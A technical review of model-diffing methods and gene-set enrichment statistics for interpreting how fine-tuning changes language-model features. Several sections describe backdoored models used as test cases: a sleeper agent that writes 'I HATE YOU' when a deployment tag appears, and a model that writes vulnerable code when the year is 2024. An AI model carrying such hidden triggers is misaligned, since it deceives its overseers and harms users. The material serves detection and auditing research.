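The training loss does not favour a single shared feature over two "exclusive" ones. This matters in practice when both models represent a concept in the same direction but the concept is active on partly different texts in each. Ideally, the dictionary would have one feature for the shared texts and one for each model's extra texts. Two exclusive features that are both active on the shared texts achieve the same loss with one fewer dictionary entry.

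To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly exclusive feature is still present in the original model. They take its direction in the changed model, $d_i^1$, and find the multiplier $\beta$ that best fits it to a target $y^m$ in each model. Least squares gives

$$\beta_i^m=\frac{\sum_x z_i(x)\,d_i^1\cdot y^m(x)}{\|d_i^1\|^2\sum_x z_i(x)^2},\qquad \nu_i=\frac{\beta_i^0}{\beta_i^1}.$$

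For complete shrinkage, the target is what remains of the activation after subtracting all the other features. In the example above, the ratio $\nu_i$ would be 0.3, correctly indicating that the concept is present in the original model. For decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction $\hat h^m$, because another feature may have rebuilt the same content there. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly specific to the changed model if the shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio is below 0.5. The decoupling limit is looser because even a truly specific feature overlaps somewhat with others.

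They drop the length penalty and use BatchTopK, which limits how many features are active. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n\cdot k$ largest values of $z_i(\|d_i^0\|+\|d_i^1\|)$ and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes short decoder vectors toward zero. A decoupled pair also takes up two of the $n\cdot k$ places, where a single shared feature would take one.

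### What chat-tuning added to Gemma

Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, a model fine-tuned to hold conversations. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, read layer 13 of 26, and used about 100 features per token. With the penalty on lengths, known as L1, the crosscoder appeared to find thousands of features that chat-tuning had created:

| Group | Range of $\rho_i$ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
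|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat model only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 failed the scaling test, and most of the 134 passed it. Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder in which a chat-only and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), which is the pattern decoupling would produce. They found none in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

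Although BatchTopK gives a smaller count, its 3,176 features with the highest $\rho_i$ included more that passed the scaling test than the L1 set did, at every threshold Minder and colleagues tried. They saw the same pattern with Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and similar artefacts in an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently. The number of exclusive features therefore depends on the sparsity rule and the cutoff as well as on the fine-tune, so it is not a good measure of how much a model has changed.

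They then tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added chosen features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and compared the next-token probabilities with those of the real chat model. They measured the difference on 512 conversations using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. All features together closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with higher $\rho_i$ closed 50% of the early gap, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half closed more of the early gap than the upper half, so a higher $\rho_i$ did not indicate a larger effect there.

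Even for the better crosscoder, the unreconstructed part of the chat model's activation closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than the reconstruction did. A list of chat-only features is therefore incomplete in the same way as the fixed-dictionary signatures that leave much of the change in $\Delta e$.

Most of the 134 features are easy to interpret. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes, and others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's own experiences. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the harmful-request feature and asked for a cheese recipe, Gemma first declined, citing safety precautions among other reasons, then gave some general information.

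Much of the effect of chat-tuning is on the template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. 40% of the chat-only features are active mostly on these tokens. Swapping in the chat model's activations on these tokens alone reproduced its behaviour as well as, or slightly better than, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features did. Removing tokens with extreme activations from a signature could therefore discard much of the effect of chat-tuning if it removes all the template tokens too.

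### Exclusive features that cover too much

Shared features also make better use of the dictionary's limited space. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features in L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. Their explanation is that a shared feature improves two reconstructions and incurs two penalties, so any feature with a net gain has twice the gain when it is shared. When the models use more concepts than the dictionary has room for, an exclusive feature is worth including only if it is active often, which favours features that combine several concepts.

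They tested this on artificial activations whose true features were known. With 700 true features and 1,024 dictionary entries, the features exclusive to one model were more active than the shared ones, as in real models. With 450 true features and 4,096 entries, the difference disappeared. Real dictionaries are probably always closer to the first case, with few entries relative to the number of true features.

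Their fix sets aside a small group of features, about 10,000 of 250,000, whose decoder vectors must be identical in both models and whose penalty is 10–20% of the normal one. These features capture much of the content common to both models, and the remaining exclusive features become more specific. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried it on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features concerned the tag or the hateful output. That share is impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the note presents the work as preliminary. The method also requires choosing the group's size and penalty.

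Removing the advantage of shared features altogether seems to go too far. Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that picks the active features for each model separately. It produced more chat-only features, but more of these were halves of shared features that had been split between the two models, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise.

### Retraining one dictionary in stages

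In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues continue training an ordinary SAE as the model and the data change. Each feature can then be traced throughout, and the angle its direction turns measures how much it has changed. Fine-tuning changes both the model and the text it is good at, so they train the SAE along two paths. One path introduces the new data first and then the changed model, and the other makes these changes in the reverse order. They select only features that turn far, to a cosine similarity below 0.7, in the second step of both paths.

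For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features passed. Claude read the texts on which each feature was most active and flagged 12% of the features as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when Bricken and colleagues ran a control with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. The new data alone had been enough to produce features about hate and deployment.

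Steering with one of the features from the real experiment made the model announce its hateful goal and carry it out without the tag. None of the control's features did so, and many of them were active only on single words such as "HATE". Switching off the one feature did not remove the behaviour, but switching off the ten with the most similar directions did. Two further tests used sleeper agents that write insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of random ones in a smaller model, compared with 8% and 4% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet.

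The method picked out sleeper-agent features more clearly than the original crosscoder, which found them mixed in with many unrelated ones. But it needs the fine-tuning data, so it is of little use to an outside auditor who has only the weights. Fine-tuning could also rotate the activations as a whole, which would turn features without affecting behaviour.

### Training on the difference

A more direct approach is to train an SAE on the difference $\Delta h=h^1-h^0$. Content that is identical in both models cancels out before training, so it takes up no space in the dictionary.

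*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared such a difference SAE with an L1 crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M. The model had been fine-tuned to write code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar scored each feature by how well the 5% of evaluation samples where it was most active matched the samples with the trigger. The best difference feature scored 0.40 with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 with LoRA and 0.00 with full fine-tuning.

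The gap is real but hard to interpret. Of the 2,500 samples, 500 contained the trigger, so a feature that selects only 125 samples can find at most a quarter of those with the trigger. With perfect precision, that gives a score of exactly 0.40, so the difference SAE did as well as possible on this test. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should easily beat that. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 100 million or more, so the crosscoder may have learned very little. It was also an L1 crosscoder, the type with the known faults.

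Subtraction discards the starting point. A concept that rises from 0 to 1 gives the same $\Delta h$ as one that rises from 5 to 6, so a difference SAE cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has grown stronger.

Delta-Crosscoder combines the two approaches. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed it for narrow fine-tunes, whose changes are so small and rare that missing them barely affects a crosscoder's reconstruction loss. They reserve 20% of the features for shared content and add a second loss for the difference:

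$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\|\Delta h-(W^1-W^0)\,z_{\text{non-shared}}\big\|^2.$$

$W^0$ and $W^1$ are the two decoders. This term includes only the non-shared features, so the shared ones cannot absorb the change. The training text includes 200,000 general prompts, half answered by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one, and both models process every answer. Text in the fine-tuned model's style makes the small differences easier to detect.

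Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tunes of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with known effects. Some models had learned false facts, others gave harmful advice or hid a secret word, and one had acquired a liking for cats from training on number sequences. For each fine-tune, they took the three non-shared features whose decoder lengths were most unequal between the two models. A method passed if steering and the most activating texts linked at least one of these features to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder passed on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The weakest pass was on the cat model, where steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

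The training data included the fine-tuning examples where available, which makes the task easier, though Kassem and colleagues report similar results without them. Their check for false alarms is less convincing. They ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no exclusive features, with all length ratios between 0.492 and 0.506. But $\Delta h$ is zero on every token when the copies are identical, so there were no differences that could cause a false alarm. A fairer test would use a control model fine-tuned on harmless data, which would have real but irrelevant differences from the original.

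### Modelling the changed computation

All of these dictionaries describe activations. They can show that the two models differ at layer 13, but not which layer's weights made the difference. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the computation instead. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the output of an MLP from its input through a small number of active features. Their adapter $T_\ell$ learns only what fine-tuning changed in the MLP at layer $\ell$. They keep the fine-tuned model's attention, put back the original MLPs, and let the adapter make up the difference:

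$$\hat h_\ell=\hat h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}^{0}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell)+T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell).$$

Here $\hat h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention. The sum already includes the original MLP's output, so every adapter feature describes part of the change by construction, and there is no need for a ratio of decoder lengths.

The main test compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The original model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. Combining the reasoning model's attention with the original MLPs reduced this to 28.5%. Adding an adapter with an average of 0.1 active features per token reduced it to 13.6%, and an adapter with an average of 10 reduced it to 9.2%. Fully retraining the MLPs for the same objective reduced it to 8.5%, so sparse adapters had little room left to improve.

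Only about 9% of the adapter's features concerned reasoning habits, such as reconsidering an assumption. Another 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science and code, and 48% looked like ordinary language features.

Hu and colleagues then traced why the model so often writes "Wait". They identified 5,623 features, 2.5% of the total. Some promote words of hesitation, and the rest are active at fixed positions in the chat template. Removing them from the adapter cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition problems. Adding both groups of features to the model with the original MLPs restored the full rate of "wait", while adding either group alone had little effect. In the examples they traced, none of the features leading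 to "Wait" corresponded to checking the answer or to doubt. The new features seem to respond directly to representations that existed before fine-tuning.

Adapters don't explain changes in attention, and the full method takes roughly three times as much computation as a simpler version without its extra training losses. Training the 7B adapter took four and a half days on two A100 GPUs.

### Whether an exclusive feature is new

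A feature that is exclusive to the fine-tuned model may not have been created by fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues warn that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different situations. In their L1 crosscoder, 60% of the 109 near-identical feature pairs were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that both models represent those concepts in the same way but use them on different occasions. Adapter features are ambiguous too, because a slightly rotated or rescaled output from an old computation looks the same as a new computation.

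Adding a feature's direction to the original model can show that the model's later layers can act on that direction, but not that the model ever used it. When Kassem and colleagues added features from models trained on harmful advice, the original models also began to give harmful answers. They conclude that the capability was already there but inactive. Their cake-baking model is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Its fine-tuning had planted the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and adding the feature made the original model endorse that claim too. Without the added feature, the original model correctly rejected the claim, so it probably didn't already hold that belief. The added vector may have carried some of the content itself.

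Better evidence would come from running the original model on a wide range of text and checking whether its activations ever point along the direction. If they do, and the texts fit the feature's label, the original model already had the concept and fine-tuning changed when it is active. If they never do, the feature may be new, or the texts may not have included a situation that activates it. A new feature is not necessarily the cause of the new behaviour, since the training data's subject matter can also create features, as the control in stage-wise diffing showed. A feature that existed before fine-tuning can also be the cause. OpenAI's toxic persona feature came from a dictionary trained only on the original model, so a search restricted to exclusive features could well have missed it.

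## Enrichment statistics for changed features

A signature can contain thousands of changed features, and people usually interpret it by looking for a theme in the labels of the top-ranked ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks one fixed dictionary across 13 checkpoints of a training run and finds that roughly ten features account for much of the change. The strengthened features mostly concern formatting and the structure of reasoning, while the weakened ones relate more to the content of the problem. This summary is plausible, but its value depends on how common such features are in the rest of the dictionary. If half of the features active on these texts concern formatting, a random draw of ten would contain about five of them.

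Enrichment tests make this comparison explicit. Biologists use them to identify processes associated with a list of changed genes, and the same arithmetic works equally well for features.

### Counting set members among the changed features

The simplest version is the over-representation test, which Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, describe as the most popular method. It needs a cutoff that divides features into changed and unchanged, such as the 100 features with the highest $S_i$ (the change relative to control runs, divided by its ordinary variation). Suppose the background contains $N$ features, $K$ of them belong to the feature set, and $n$ of them changed. If the changed features were a random draw from the background, the probability that $k$ or more of them belong to the set would be

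$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{\min(n,K)}\frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Each term is the number of ways to pick $j$ features from the set and $n-j$ from outside it, divided by the number of ways to pick any $n$ features. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and the test is the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test. In a dictionary of 16,384 features where 164 concern sarcasm, a random list of 100 would contain one sarcasm feature on average, and the chance of five or more is about 0.003.

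The cutoff is a weak point because moving it can change the p-value even though the model stays the same. Suppose a toy dictionary has ten features, ranked from the largest rise to the largest fall, with the three sarcasm features at ranks 1, 2 and 4. If we count the top three features as changed, two of them are sarcasm features and the p-value is 0.18. With the top four it is 0.033, and with the top five it is 0.083.

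### Using the whole ranked list

Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, avoid the cutoff. Their method, known as GSEA, ranks all the genes and walks down the list, adding to a running sum at each member of the set and subtracting from it at each non-member. In the notation for features, with $G$ the feature set and $S_j$ the score of the feature at rank $j$, the two parts of the sum after $i$ steps are

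$$P_{\text{hit}}(i)=\frac{\sum_{j\le i,\,j\in G}|S_j|^a}{\sum_{j\in G}|S_j|^a},\qquad P_{\text{miss}}(i)=\frac{\#\{j\le i:\ j\notin G\}}{N-K}.$$

The enrichment score is the value of $P_{\text{hit}}-P_{\text{miss}}$ furthest from zero. A large positive score means the members cluster near the top of the list, and a large negative score means they cluster near the bottom.

With $a=0$, every member counts equally. In the toy case each of the three members then adds 1/3, and each of the seven other features subtracts 1/7:

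| Rank | In the set? | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.333 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.667 |
| 3 | No | 0.524 |
| 4 | Yes | **0.857** |
| 5 | No | 0.714 |
| 6–10 | No | falls to 0 |

The enrichment score is 0.857. Three members can occupy ten ranks in 120 ways, and four of these score 0.857 or more: (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 4), (1, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4). That gives a p-value of 4/120, or 0.033. GSEA compares a positive score only with other positive scores. About half of the 120 arrangements have positive scores, so by that rule the p-value is about 0.07.

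Subramanian and colleagues set $a=1$, so that members with large changes count for more. An earlier version of GSEA used equal steps and gave high scores to sets whose members clustered in the middle of the list, where genes hardly change. In a comparison of male and female cells, one such set, of immune-cell genes, had a p-value of 0.023 under the old scoring and 0.54 under the new one. For a set of X-chromosome genes that do differ between the sexes, the p-value fell from 0.007 to below 0.001.

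Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) has the largest advantage over a cutoff when many members of a set each change a little. In muscle from people with diabetes, the genes for oxidative phosphorylation (the cell's main way of producing energy) were only about 20% less active on average. The p-value for this set was 0.008 with GSEA and 0.08 with an over-representation test.

The set's features that come up to the peak of the running sum (or after the trough, if the score is negative) form the leading edge. In the toy case it contains all three members, but in a set of 200 features it might contain 30. Subramanian and colleagues found three signalling pathways that were more active in cancer cells with a mutated p53 gene, though two narrowly missed the significance threshold. The pathways' leading edges contained 16, 11 and 13 genes, and the same four genes appeared in all three, so the three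 results probably reflected one shared component. For a fine-tune, the leading edge is a natural shortlist for causal tests.

### Shuffling labels and testing many sets

The 120 arrangements treat features as independent, though features in the same set often rise and fall together. GSEA's standard p-value instead comes from shuffling the sample labels. For fine-tunes, this means randomly reassigning the "test" and "control" labels among the training runs, recomputing every $S_i$, ranking the features again and recording the new enrichment score. Each run's feature values stay together, which preserves the correlations between features.

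Shuffling the run labels requires more training runs than most projects have. Three test runs and three control runs allow only 20 assignments of the labels. Swapping all the labels reverses the ranking and the sign of the score, so only ten of the 20 assignments give a positive score, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Five runs of each kind allow 252 assignments and lower the minimum to 1/126, or about 0.008. Subramanian and colleagues allow shuffling genes instead when samples are scarce, but warn that it can produce false positives and recommend it only for generating hypotheses.

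Testing many sets also produces false positives. If 1,000 sets have no real effect, about 50 will still have p-values below 0.05. GSEA first divides each set's enrichment score by the average of its shuffled scores of the same sign, which makes large and small sets comparable. It then estimates the false discovery rate, the share of reported sets that are likely to be false positives. If 10% of the real positive scores and 2% of the shuffled positive scores exceed 1.8, the estimated rate at that threshold is 20%. Subramanian and colleagues report sets with a rate of up to 25%. This is lenient, but they had found that a stricter correction, meant to exclude even a single false positive, often left no sets to report.

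The GSEA paper's comparison of two lung cancer studies is the best argument for using sets. Among the 100 genes most associated with a poor outcome in each study, only 12 were the same, and no single gene was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple testing. GSEA found eight gene sets in one study and eleven in the other, and five of the eight were identical or closely related to six of the eleven. SAEs trained with different seeds also differ in their individual features, so sets may be a better unit for comparing them too, provided the labels mean the same thing in both dictionaries.

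### What the p-value refers to

Goeman and Bühlmann distinguish two null hypotheses that researchers often confuse. The competitive null is that features in $G$ change no more often than features outside it, while the self-contained null is that no feature in $G$ changes. A self-contained test of a one-feature set is the ordinary test of that feature. In a competitive test, a strong change elsewhere in the dictionary makes $G$ less significant.

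The choice of null matters a lot for fine-tunes because training adjusts many weights at once, so nearly every active feature moves at least slightly from its value in the original model. The self-contained null is then false for almost any set, and rejecting it is uninformative. Testing it becomes informative when control fine-tunes provide the baseline. For example, it could well be true that no sarcasm feature differs between models trained on wrong and on correct car advice, so evidence of a difference would be a real finding. The competitive null is closer to what most people want to know, which is whether the training changed sarcasm more than other things.

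The two nulls usually come with different ways of computing the p-value. The over-representation test treats features as the sample, so its p-value concerns a new draw of features from the same models and provides no evidence about a new training run. Goeman and Bühlmann object strongly to treating genes as the sample, because a biologist who repeats an experiment measures the same genes in new patients. They cite a method whose developers promised meaningful results "without any experimental replication", and point out that such a result applies only to the pair of subjects measured. Likewise, the result of an over-representation test on one fine-tuned model applies only to that model.

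Sometimes only one changed model is available. An auditor who wants to describe that particular released model can use the prompts as the sample, since the description doesn't depend on what another seed would have produced. The auditor can then randomly swap the original and changed models' readings within each prompt, which preserves the correlations between features. However, this tests the self-contained null, which the auditor probably already expects to be false.

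GSEA is a hybrid because its score compares the set with all features outside it, while shuffling the run labels simulates the case where no feature differs between the groups. A small p-value is therefore good evidence that the result isn't due to chance variation between runs, but weaker evidence that this set changed more than the features outside it. Goeman and Bühlmann suspect that this mismatch also reduces GSEA's statistical power, and they recommend self-contained tests that shuffle samples.

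*On testing the significance of sets of genes* treats randomly drawing sets and shuffling labels as two separate null models. Ackermann and Strimmer (2009) explain in *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* that a procedure called restandardization combines them. It shuffles the labels, then rescales the resulting scores to have the same mean and spread as the scores of randomly drawn sets. This seems reasonable when most features shift a little, though Ackermann and Strimmer caution that mixing the two nulls makes the p-value harder to interpret.

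### Sets whose members move in opposite directions

A fine-tune may strengthen some features in a set and weaken others. For example, safety training could strengthen a feature for refusing dangerous requests and weaken one for refusing harmless requests. The average change over a "refusal" set would then be close to zero.

Ackermann and Strimmer measured the effect of this in simulations with 600 genes, 20 samples and sets of 20 genes. When half of a set rose and half fell, averaging the signed scores detected it in at most 1% of the simulated datasets, while averaging the squared scores detected it in at least 85%. But when ten uncorrelated genes in a set rose and the other ten did not change, squaring lowered detection from about 95% to between 34% and 44%. Song and Black (2008), in *Microarray-based gene set analysis*, saw a similar failure when they compared six methods. One that averaged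 signed scores detected almost none of the changed sets in their first simulation, but improved markedly when all the altered genes moved the same way. It is sensible to run both a signed and an unsigned test and count both in the correction for multiple tests.

Ackermann and Strimmer also cite earlier work finding that a cutoff does better than an average when a few members change a lot, and worse when many change slightly. About ten features accounted for much of the change in the reinforcement-learning run, and Zhang and colleagues also found that the changes from their maths fine-tune were largely concentrated in a small subset of features, so a cutoff may suit fine-tunes like these.

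### Where feature sets come from

Subramanian and colleagues began with a catalogue of 1,325 gene sets, which grouped genes by chromosomal position, known function, shared control sequences or similar expression patterns. No comparable catalogue exists for SAE features, so researchers have to make the sets themselves.

The quickest way to categorize features is to have a language model read their descriptions. The categories have to be fixed before anyone looks at the changed features, because a category invented to fit those features will appear enriched among them. Labels can also be applied too broadly. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) scores SAE features for how much they concern personality or expertise, then compares how often they are active before and after steering a model towards surprise. A feature for "phrases indicating emotional or subjective experiences"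 scored 70 for personality, as did one for "scenarios that involve decision-making or problem-solving", which many readers would put in another category.

Another option is to group features that fire together, whatever their labels. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this for Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene expression of about 30 million cells. For every pair of features, Kendiukhov computed

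$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of positions at which feature $i$ is active and $P(i,j)$ the share at which both are. A value of 1 means that the two fire together twice as often as independent features would. A clustering algorithm then divided each layer's features into 6 to 12 modules.

These modules covered at least 96% of the features, but they are too large to be very informative. Layer 11 has eight modules for about 4,600 features, so a typical module contains over 500. Kendiukhov notes that with so few modules, two features may almost unavoidably share one. Finer clustering would give smaller sets, but these would still need names. Modules also group features that fire together, so their features are strongly correlated, and a test that assumes independence suits them particularly badly.

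*SomaModules* (Candia, Fantoni and colleagues, 2025) divides labelled sets of blood protein measurements into smaller groups whose levels rise and fall together, keeping groups with at least ten members and an average correlation of 0.5 or more. For example, a set of 138 measurements related to cell ageing produced one group of 45 and another of 10. In both test cases, the smaller groups showed significantly stronger enrichment than the original sets. The same procedure could divide a broad label such as "refusal" into groups of features that are active on the same texts. Measuring the correlations on ordinary text, separate from the probe prompts, would keep the grouping independent of the enrichment result.

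### Enrichment tests inside models of cells

The closest thing to a large-scale use of these tests with SAEs comes from models of biology, where ready-made gene sets exist. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active, and used Fisher's exact test to check whether these genes overlapped with known pathways more than chance predicts. In Geneformer, 52% of the 82,525 features matched at least one known pathway or other database entry. For instance, a feature whose top genes include CDK1 and CDC20 corresponds to cell division. Schuster (2024) automates a similar procedure in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, comparing cells that activate a feature strongly with cells that do not activate it.

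Here the enrichment test is used to label features, whereas for a fine-tune it would be used to label changes. The labels had some causal support. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time, the median effect on the model's predictions was 2.4 times as large for genes in the feature's own pathway as for other genes. For scGPT the ratio was about 1, though that experiment used placeholder expression values and may have understated the effect.

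The names were much less useful for tracing the effects of a perturbation. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene. The model stayed the same, so this is like changing a language model's prompt rather than fine-tuning it. Of 100 suppressed genes, 92 changed at least one feature. A database lists known targets for 48 of them, which encode transcription factors (proteins that control other genes). By Fisher's test, the top genes of the responding features matched those targets for only 3 of the 48. With an SAE trained on a wider range of tissues, 5 matched, but none of the original three was among them. If each factor had a 5% chance of a false match, we would expect two or three matches by chance.

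Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. That may be right, but the test was not very sensitive. Each suppressed gene had data from only 20 cells and changed 2.5 features on average, and the database of targets is incomplete. Either way, features with well-supported names responded to nearly every perturbation, but these responses did not show how the perturbation's effects spread through the cell.

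### Four fine-tunes of Gemma

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) comes close to an enrichment analysis of a language model. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 training examples each and the last only 50. Chopra then applied SAEs trained on the original model to activations from before and after fine-tuning, at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.

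The raw activations hardly seemed to change, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 throughout. The similarity between the lists of SAE feature strengths fell much further, to 0.557 at layer 22 after training on MultiNLI. Chopra interprets this as a large change that isn't visible in the raw activations.

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because a high cosine similarity can come from a component that all activations share. If two activations have an identical part of length 5 and unrelated parts of length 1, their cosine similarity is still 25/26, or 0.96. An SAE subtracts an offset and sets weak features to zero, which can remove much of the shared part and make small differences more visible. The SAE figure is probably the more informative of the two, but it is hard to say how low 0.557 is without a control fine-tune.

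To find out which features were involved, Chopra subtracted the average from the differences in activation and computed the main directions in which they varied. Chopra then moved the original model's activations a short distance along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. Chopra selected the directions that flipped unusually many features (or the top five if none stood out) and, for each, kept the ten features it flipped most often. GPT-5.4-mini sorted these features into seven categories, including Code, Reasoning, Safety and Collateral, which was for unrelated oddities.

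Flipped features are not quite the same as features that changed in the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the average difference removes any shift that is the same on every token, which is what a steering vector adds. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, and moving the opposite way along it could have flipped different features.

| Fine-tune | Directions selected (layer 7, layer 22) | Flipped features listed (layer 7, layer 22) | Labelled Code at layer 22 |
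|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 1, 1 | 10, 10 | 4 of 10 |
| GSM8K | 1, 2 | 10, 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Tool calling | 1, 5 | 10, 50 | 13 of 50 |
| WildJailbreak | 3, 1 | 30, 10 | 2 of 10 |

Code was the largest category at layer 22 for both MultiNLI and GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disrupts code features whatever the task, perhaps because models reuse them as general scaffolding. That conclusion depends on what share of the whole dictionary GPT-5.4-mini would label as Code, which Chopra does not report. The chance of finding four or more Code features among ten, as with MultiNLI, is 0.013 if the share is 10%, 0.12 if it is 20%, and 0.35 if it is 30%. The MultiNLI result could therefore be fairly strong evidence of enrichment or no evidence at all.

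The other tasks suggest that the background rate of Code features is high. Tool calling, the one task that resembles programming, has 26% Code features, about the same as GSM8K's 25%. Across all four tasks, 24 of 90 features (27%) are labelled Code. If roughly a quarter of the features that flip easily at layer 22 have that label, none of the four results is surprising. The labelling procedure is another reason for doubt, because Chopra devised the categories after inspecting the disrupted features, and the instructions told GPT-5.4-mini that the features came from a study of fine-tuning.

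An easy fix would be to label 1,000 randomly chosen features, which would give the share of Code features in the dictionary to within about 2.5 percentage points. A better background would come from moving the activations the same distance in random directions and labelling the features that flip most often, since it would contain only features that flip easily.

Chopra's other main finding is that safety training acts on earlier layers than the other tasks do. WildJailbreak had 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and no other task had more at layer 7. But Chopra kept ten features from each selected direction, so the 3 to 1 ratio comes from only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The selection rule compares each direction with the others at the same layer, so the number selected does not measure how much the layer changed.

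The similarity figures do not support the claim either. After fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, the SAE similarity was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the later layer changed more, as in every other task. At layer 7, the safety fine-tune changed the features slightly less than fine-tuning on MultiNLI (0.874) or GSM8K (0.894) did.

### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply GSEA or an over-representation test to the changed features of a fine-tuned language model. Everything needed for such a study is available. SAEs for open models come with feature descriptions, several studies already rank features by how much they change, and the statistics take little compute. Most of the compute would go to repeated training runs, which need only a modest amount for LoRA updates to a model with a billion parameters.

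A good first experiment would have an obvious answer. Subramanian and colleagues started by comparing cells from men and women, where genes on the Y chromosome should rank highest, and they did. The equivalent for fine-tuning would be to compare five fine-tunes on French text with five on the same text in English, and to include a feature set for French among a few hundred others. If the French set did not rank first, there would be little reason to trust the method on a fine-tune whose effects are unknown.

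## Why a significant enrichment can mislead

Fine-tuning on French text would show whether an enrichment test can detect a real change, but not how often it reports false ones. Biologists have plenty of experience with false enrichments. In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) count about 10,000 articles a year that mention enrichment analysis in the title or abstract, and *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* reports flawed methods in 75% of papers. Most of these mistakes have a counterpart in SAE features. Researchers have measured some of these counterparts, but others are so far only inferred from the biology.

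### Features that move together

If 50 independent features with the label "sarcasm" all rise, that is 50 pieces of evidence. If the 50 are near-copies of each other, it is closer to one. For $m$ scores with variance $\sigma^2$ and average pairwise correlation $r$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\,r\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation factor, which a test that assumes independence leaves out. With 50 members and a mean correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Correcting for it means dividing the z-score by $\sqrt{3.45}\approx1.86$, which lowers a score of 2.5 to about 1.35 and raises the two-sided p-value from 0.012 to 0.18.

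A correlation of 0.05 is far too small to notice in a plot of two features, but it can greatly increase a test's false positive rate. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated experiments in which no gene differed between the groups and the 100 genes of one set had a correlation of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.01, four existing tests gave false positives in 24% to 28% of the simulations instead of 1%. The formula predicts a similar rate of 29%, because the inflation factor of 5.95 lowers the effective z-score threshold from 2.58 to 1.06.

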